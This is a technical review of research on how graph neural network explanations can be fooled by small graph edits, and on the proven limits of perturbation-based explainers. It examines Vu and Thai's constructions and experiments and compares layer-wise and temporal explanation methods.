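Deliberately chosen edits to a graph can change an explanation far more than random ones. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) changed two edges in a graph without changing the model's prediction, and up to 70% of the edges in the explanation changed. They did not allow edits that removed edges of the original explanation, so the explainer could still have chosen those edges. Similar edits changed 50% of the edges chosen by a surrogate-based explainer, even though the edits were not designed to target it.

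Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, also found that small edits could greatly change explanations without changing the prediction. Edits designed to affect PGExplainer also affected GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and Grad-CAM. This matters for fraud detection because a fraudster could add a few transactions that leave an account flagged but direct investigators towards innocent accounts.

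The 70% figure needs a baseline, because GNNExplainer's explanations can change even when the graph and the model stay the same. In Kosan and colleagues' tests on IMDB-B, about seven of its ten edges changed between random seeds. One of the methods used by Li, Pang and colleagues tries several edits and keeps the one that changes the explanation most, which would favour edits that happened to coincide with a large random change. Repeating the explainer on the unedited graph would show how much of the difference comes from the edit.

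### Error or real change

When a small edit to a graph changes the explanation, the change is an error only if the model still depends on the same parts of the graph. Li, Geisler and colleagues hypothesise that small edits that preserve the prediction are very likely to preserve the essence of what the model has learned. Such edits leave the trained weights unchanged, but the model may depend on different parts of the edited graph even when it predicts the same label.

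In the four-node graph, adding an edge between b and c raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.65. Deleting c–d from the original graph lowers the probability to 0.45 and flips the label, but deleting it from the edited graph lowers the probability only to 0.56 and leaves the label unchanged. A counterfactual explainer that returned c–d before the edit should therefore give a different answer after it.

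Li, Pang and colleagues describe a social network user whom a model flags as malicious because of links to other malicious users. Someone adds links to normal users, and the explainer then attributes the flag to those links. In a model that averages messages, the new links do affect the output, because they dilute the messages from the malicious users. An explanation would therefore be correct to give them negative scores, but wrong to present them as reasons for the flag.

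When an edit to a graph changes the explanation, a user can investigate by deleting the same edges from the original and edited graphs. If the model responds the same way in both, the new explanation is probably a fault of the explainer. If the responses differ, the model's dependence on those edges has changed, and the explanation may need to change too. The user can also score the old explanation on the edited graph. If it scores as well as the new one, the explainer may have switched between two valid explanations. These checks need only queries to the model, but the results depend on which deletions the user tries.

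## What queries alone cannot reveal

Some differences between models stay hidden whichever deletions the user tries. *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu and Thai, 2023) proves three results of this kind. Each proof constructs two models that respond identically to every perturbation of a certain type but compute their responses differently. An explainer that uses only the responses has no basis for explaining the two models differently, so if their correct explanations differ, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The affected methods include Vu and Thai's own PGM-Explainer.

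The proofs concern temporal graph neural networks, which process data that change over time, such as traffic speeds on a road network. At each time step, the model combines the current node features with values it stored at the previous step. The results about paths and maxima also apply to static networks, where they are easier to follow.

### The correct answer and the bound

To call an explanation wrong, Vu and Thai first have to define the right one. They use a Bayesian network with one variable for each node of the input graph. The variable represents everything the node sends: its messages in every layer, any value it stores for the next time step, and its output. This Bayesian network is the "transparent model" of a graph neural network if every independence it implies holds for the real messages, and if it has no unnecessary arrows. Write Φ<sub>1</sub> and Φ<sub>2</sub> for the two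 models, I for the transparent model, 𝒢 for a class of explainers and S for the allowed inputs. The proof then needs two conditions:

$$g(\Phi_1(X)) = g(\Phi_2(X)) \quad \text{for all } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and all } X \in S$$

$$I(\Phi_1(X)) \neq I(\Phi_2(X)) \quad \text{for some } X \in S$$

Under the first condition, every explainer in the class returns the same explanation for both models. Under the second, the correct explanations differ for at least one input.

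Vu and Thai satisfy both conditions by building gates into the models. A node that holds the value x sends ReLU(x − s), which is x − s or zero, whichever is larger. If s is 0, the gate is open and the node sends x, or zero if x is negative. If s is a large number K, the gate is closed and the node sends zero, as long as x is at most K. A similar threshold keeps the outputs of most nodes at zero. All three results therefore assume that no input value exceeds K. Vu and Thai argue that this bound matters little in practice, because training can make K arbitrarily large and explainers that sample close to the input give little weight to large changes.

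### Which path carried the signal

Four nodes form a square with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. A two-layer network has to output node 3's value at node 1, and the signal can travel through either node 2 or node 4. One model has an open gate at node 2 and a closed gate at node 4, and a second model has the reverse.

Let K be 10 and node 3's value be 8. In the first layer, node 3 sends 8 to both node 2 and node 4. In the second layer, only the node with the open gate passes it on to node 1. Both models output 8, and changing any feature to another value up to 10 affects both outputs equally. An explainer that changes only features must therefore treat nodes 2 and 4 alike. Including both adds a false positive, and leaving out both omits the node that carried the signal.

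Query access is enough to tell the models apart by deleting edge 1–2. The output falls to 0 if the signal went through node 2 and stays at 8 if it went through node 4.

Inputs above K can also expose the gates, because a closed gate only subtracts K. If node 3's value is 12, node 1 receives 12 through the open gate and 2 through the closed one, so the output is 14. The extra 2 shows that a second, partly blocked path exists. Both models output 14, because nodes 2 and 4 have the same neighbours and hold the same value after the first layer. The user therefore has to look at predictions for other nodes to find out which path is blocked. If node 4's value is 15 and the rest are 0, the model that uses node 4 outputs 10 at nodes 2 and 4, while the other model outputs 0 everywhere.

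However, a query-only user does not know K, and such large inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. The theorem also holds for every K, so for any limit on an explainer's feature changes, there is a pair of models that the explainer cannot tell apart within that limit.

### A maximum that hides a node

The result for edge deletion uses three nodes in a line, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Node 1 must output the larger of the values at nodes 2 and 3, which are fixed at 5 and 3. One model has an open gate at node 3 and does this correctly. The other has a closed gate there and outputs node 2's value.

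| Edges present | 1–2 and 2–3 | 1–2 only | 2–3 only | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with node 3's gate open | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with node 3's gate closed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

No combination of deletions shows that node 3 feeds the maximum in one of the models. Fractional edge weights don't help either, because shrinking node 3's message cannot make it exceed node 2's. Raising node 3's value from 3 to 7 does separate the models, giving outputs of 7 and 5. An explainer that adds edges, as TraP2 can, would also separate them, because an extra edge between nodes 1 and 3 gives outputs of 8 and 5.

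It is debatable whether an explainer that leaves out node 3 has failed. When the gate is open, node 2 passes on node 3's value, and the transparent model records this. But the maximum discards that value, so node 3 has no effect on the prediction at these feature values. A counterfactual explainer that considers only deletions would therefore be correct to leave it out, although this would not show that node 3 could never matter.

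### Where a temporal network stores information

The third pair of models also uses the line of three nodes. Node 1 must output the largest value that node 3 has had so far. In one model, node 3 sends its current value at each step and node 1 stores the largest value received. In the other, node 3 stores its own largest value and sends that.

Suppose node 3's value is 8 at step 1 and 2 at step 2. Both models output 8 at the end. They compute the same function of the features, so changing features at any step cannot separate them. An ordinary edge deletion applies to every time step, and deleting either edge reduces both outputs to 0. Deleting an edge at only one step gives different results:

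| Edge deleted | Output if node 1 stores the maximum | Output if node 3 stores the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| 1–2 at both steps | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 at step 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1–2 at step 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2–3 at step 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2–3 at step 2 | 8 | 0 |

Deleting edge 2–3 at step 1 fails because it prevents node 3 from storing the value, which in this construction must first travel to node 2 and back. The user therefore has to choose the right edge as well as the right step.

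Vu and Thai suggest perturbing only certain time steps, but their models take one adjacency matrix for the whole series, so a user limited to queries cannot submit such a perturbation. The result about memory is therefore more serious in practice than the other two, where a different kind of query resolves the ambiguity. The memory result does not extend to static networks, because without stored values both models send node 3's value through node 2 and have the same transparent model.

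### How solid the constructions are

Two of the constructions need small repairs to work as described. For the line with fixed features, Vu and Thai compute the maximum of three numbers with a formula that is not quite correct. For 5, 3 and 0, it gives 6 instead of 5. The model with the open gate would then output 6 and the other model 5, so one could tell the models apart by deleting edge 2–3. A static network needs only the maximum of two numbers, and a similar formula computes that exactly. A temporal network can compute the maximum of three numbers with one more layer.

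In the memory pair, the constants printed in the table close node 3's gate, which contradicts the text and would make the output 0. Two of the starting values also need correcting. *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu and Thai, 2022), an earlier version of the paper with fuller proofs, has the same errors. The conclusions still hold once these errors are corrected.

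The definition of the transparent model is also not enough to recover the actual path in the square. When node 2's gate is open, nodes 2 and 3 exchange values, so over two layers each sends both values. A Bayesian network with an arrow from node 3 to node 1 then fits the messages as well as one with an arrow from node 2 to node 1. The transparent models of the pair still differ, because node 4 is isolated in one and node 2 in the other.

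A more basic objection to the square is that it needs a separate constant for each node. Vu and Thai say that their results cover common architectures such as the GCN and GraphSAGE, but these networks use the same weights at every node. Two nodes with the same neighbours can therefore behave differently only if their own features differ, and an explainer can change those features. A model trained on one fixed road network could have a constant for each node, but a model for molecules normally would not. If nodes 2 and 4 had different numbers of neighbours, a network with shared weights could base the gate on that difference instead.

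The other two results don't depend on separate constants. For the line with fixed features, one network could take the maximum over all nodes within two hops and the other over direct neighbours only. For the memory pair, one network could find the maximum within two hops at each step and then store the largest result, while the other could store each node's own largest value and then take the maximum of these within two hops. Both orders give the same output for every input, even without a bound K, so the memory result is the hardest to dismiss as a product of unusual weights.

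### Experiments on circles and road networks

Vu and Thai tested the result about paths on a circle of six nodes, one of which is activated. A two-layer network has to pass the activation to the nodes two hops away. Each of those nodes has only one path to the activated node, so the true explanation has two edges.

| | Edge true-positive rate | Edge false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy edge deletion | 1.00 | 0.00 |
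| GNNExplainer, changing node features | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer, changing features and edges | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The circle has six edges, so a false-positive rate of 0.50 means GNNExplainer wrongly included two of the four irrelevant edges. This fits the theorem, because an explainer that cannot tell the target's two neighbours apart would return the paths on both sides.

The result for features and edges together has a different cause. Greedy deletion solves the task perfectly, so the model's responses contain enough information, and GNNExplainer failed to use it. Its rates match those expected from picking two of the four nearby edges at random. Vu and Thai's theorem about combined perturbations concerns temporal memory and does not apply to a static circle, although they present this result as further support for their claim. The table has no row for GNNExplainer with edge changes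 alone. Such a row would have separated the effect of the perturbation from the effect of the explainer.

Different experiments in the earlier version of the paper suggest that no type of perturbation is always best. On eight synthetic datasets, GNNExplainer was most accurate on GCN models when it changed both features and edges. On GIN models, changing only edges was worst on six of the eight datasets, and changing only features was usually best. Changing only features also gave the highest fidelity on three citation networks. The accuracies are not fully comparable, because the score for feature changes counts correct nodes and the score for edge changes counts correct edges. Still, a type of perturbation that in theory cannot identify paths can do well on benchmarks where the task is only to identify the nodes in a motif.

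For temporal networks, Vu and Thai built pairs of models from separately trained layers. In a synthetic task on a six-node circle, each model predicted the largest signal seen at the opposite node. One stored information only at the source node, while the other used the whole graph. They also built pairs that predicted traffic speeds in Shenzhen and Los Angeles from past measurements. In both cities, the two models had identical outputs but differed in how many nodes carried information between time steps and in the range of values they stored.

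These experiments show that realistic models can form such pairs, even without hand-set weights. But Vu and Thai combined the layers so that the outputs would match, whereas two models trained independently on the same traffic data would probably differ somewhat in their predictions. Vu and Thai write in the abstract that failures can occur frequently in real-world scenarios, but none of the experiments measures how often they do.

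### Explaining behaviour and explaining mechanism

The proofs assume that a good explainer must explain two models differently if their transparent models differ. Someone who wants to understand a model's behaviour could reject this assumption. For the memory pair, "the output is the largest value node 3 has had so far" is true of both models and lets a user predict every output on the intact graph. Factual and counterfactual explanations, Shapley values and fidelity scores depend only on outputs. If two models respond identically to the relevant perturbations, these are the same for both models, so an explainer that gives both the same explanation is right about both.

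Explaining a model's mechanism requires more than describing its input-output behaviour, and the difference can matter in practice. Suppose the nodes are traffic sensors and the link between sensors 1 and 2 fails at step 2. If node 1 stores the maximum, the output is still 8, but if node 3 stores it, the output drops to 0. This difference cannot be predicted from the description that covered both models in normal operation. An engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know which stored values to inspect. An auditor who reports that a signal travelled through node 2 is making a claim about the mechanism, whatever method produced it.

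The two positions are closer than they seem, because in every pair that Vu and Thai construct, the difference in mechanism also changes behaviour under some perturbation outside the class they considered. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which differences count as behaviour and which count as mechanism. For the square and the line with fixed features, a user can usually resolve the question by trying both feature changes and deletions. The disagreement is sharper for the memory pair, because the interface does not accept the perturbation that separates the models. A user who will never face a link failure at a single step may not need the answer, but then the explanation should not include a claim about where the information was stored.

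### What internal access adds

Gradients do not necessarily solve the problem, because two models that give the same output for every feature value in a range also have the same gradients with respect to those features. An explainer that adjusts a feature mask therefore gets no new information about the square. Reading embeddings is more useful. In the line with fixed features, node 2's representation after the first layer contains node 3's value of 3 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. Vu and Thai list PGExplainer among the black-box methods their results cover, but it reads embeddings, and the theorems apply only to algorithms that work from the model's responses.

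With internal access, an explainer can also treat the same edge separately in each layer. In the square with node 2's gate open, the edge between nodes 2 and 3 matters only in the first layer, and the edge between nodes 1 and 2 only in the second. An ordinary edge mask cannot show this order because it has only one number per edge. GraphMask, from *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), learns to predict which edges to keep in each layer from that layer's node representations and messages. It returns one subgraph per layer and is designed to drop only edges that do not influence the prediction.

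A gradient can measure the same thing without training. He and colleagues proved that gradients match the effect of deletion more closely when each layer has its own edge weights. In a linear network without bias terms, the output is a sum over paths, and each path uses exactly one edge in each layer. Changing the weight of one edge in one layer therefore changes the output linearly, so the gradient equals the effect of suppressing that message. The gradients for all edges in a layer also add up to the output. This fails for ordinary edge masks, which use the same weight for an edge in every layer, because a path can cross the same edge in two layers and then depends on the square of its weight.

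For nonlinear networks, they prove a similar result only on average, assuming that all ReLU units are active independently with the same probability. In their infection task, however, layer-wise gradients and layer-wise deletion gave very similar scores in all four layers. He and colleagues also used the layers to find whole paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but information moves only forward through the layers, so an efficient algorithm can find the highest-scoring path. In a test limited to nodes with a single correct path, the algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate search.

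Layer-wise methods that score edges by their effect on the final output would still miss node 3 in the line with fixed features. The maximum discards node 3's message, so the gradient is zero in every layer. A user would have to read the intermediate values to see that the message arrived.

### Asking what the model predicts at each layer

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines intermediate values by turning them into predictions. It takes the first l layers of a trained network, attaches the network's original final predictor, and runs this shortened model on the graph. It then searches for a connected subgraph that explains the prediction at layer l, favouring nodes that influence many others and nodes whose embeddings differ from those around them.

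In one example, a three-layer GCN labelled a fraudulent review as benign. Shortened models with one and two layers predicted "fraud", so the error appeared in the third layer. Comparing the explanations pointed to a benign review three hops away as the likely cause. An explainer that sees only the final output could identify the same review but would not show at which layer the prediction changed.

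The final predictor was trained on the last layer's output, so its predictions from earlier layers may be misleading. To try to prevent this, Yu and colleagues accept a factual explanation at layer l only if the full and shortened models agree on the original graph and also give the same prediction on the explanation alone. In the fraud example, if the shortened model predicts "fraud" and the full model predicts "benign", this rule allows no valid explanation at that layer. The rule therefore excludes the layers where the model changes its prediction, which are the most important ones for diagnosis.

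SliceGX had the best deletion and sufficiency fidelity on all six datasets tested, including a perfect sufficiency score of 0 on Tree-Cycles. That score is less impressive than it looks, because explanations could contain up to 5% of the dataset's nodes, or about 44. A node in a binary tree has at most 21 others within three hops, not counting attached cycles, so the whole computation graph could have fit in many of the explanations. SliceGX also returns the whole neighbourhood when its search fails.

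Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, built a query language on top of SliceGX. A user can ask for an explanation of a node at a chosen layer and restrict it to a size or pattern. In a demonstration on fraud data, a user retrained the third layer based on the explanations, and test accuracy rose from 0.742 to 0.839. This doesn't show that the explanations identified the right layer, as the paper acknowledges, because there was no comparison with retraining another layer. The paper also leaves open how often the check for agreement between the models rejects an explanation.

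The *SliceGX* paper says the original model can be a black box, but the method has to run individual layers and read their embeddings, so it needs much more than query-only access.

### Whether temporal explainers perturb single time steps

Some temporal networks accept a different graph at each step, which makes the perturbation that Vu and Thai recommend possible. Snapshot-based networks process a series of complete graphs. Event-based networks process a stream of time-stamped interactions, so deleting one event removes a link at only one moment.

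*GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) covers both types. For snapshot-based networks, it generates a separate subgraph for each snapshot, so it can keep an edge at one step and drop it at another. It then combines the subgraphs into one explanation. TPGM-Explainer, an earlier method that the paper reviews, applies PGM-Explainer to each time step and fits Bayesian networks to the results. Both methods can vary the graph over time, but neither is designed to show where the model stores information.

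*Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* (2026) scores subgraphs by combining structural influence with time decay. This suits models in which old events gradually lose their effect. The score could be misleading for the memory pair, where a high value at step 1 can determine the output at any later step.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) addresses memory in event-based networks, where each event updates a stored memory for the two nodes involved and a later stage combines the memories into a prediction. T-GNNExplainer, a widely cited method, searches for important events by removing them, but only from the later stage. The memories still contain the effects of the removed events, so the method misses much of what those events did.

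Xiong and colleagues instead trace the prediction backwards through the network and assign each event its share, including any that passed through memory. They tested this on a simulated epidemic among 500 people, where the model predicts who is infected and the true explanation is a chain of contacts. The score measures whether the top-ranked events contain a complete chain, averaged over different numbers of top events.

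| | Score for recovering the chain |
|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.055 |
| T-GNNExplainer, adapted to perturb memories | 0.021 |
| Deleting one event at a time | 0.352 |
| Tracing, later stage only | 0.104 |
| Tracing, including memory | 0.844 |

The two tracing results differ mainly in whether they include memory, so they are good evidence that most of the relevant information passed through memory. Deleting one event at a time, which is closest to Vu and Thai's suggestion and needs only queries, did better than both versions of T-GNNExplainer but worse than tracing. The adapted version's poor score shows that perturbing memories is not enough if the search for events is weak.

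Deleting one input at a time can miss an important input if another can serve as its backup. In another test, the model had to detect groups of attackers in a social network. Deleting one event at a time worked about as well as tracing when there was one group, but often failed when there were several.

On a dataset of political events, tracing beat a simple gradient method when the evaluator removed the top-ranked events (0.098 versus 0.003), but did slightly worse when the evaluator added them to an empty graph (0.173 versus 0.198). Tracing also requires full access to the network's weights and internal values.

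The time that single-event deletion takes depends on the size of the data. The political dataset has 468,558 events, and one run of the model takes about a minute, so testing every event would take about 325 days. The attacker graphs have only about 50 events each, and testing all of them takes about a second.
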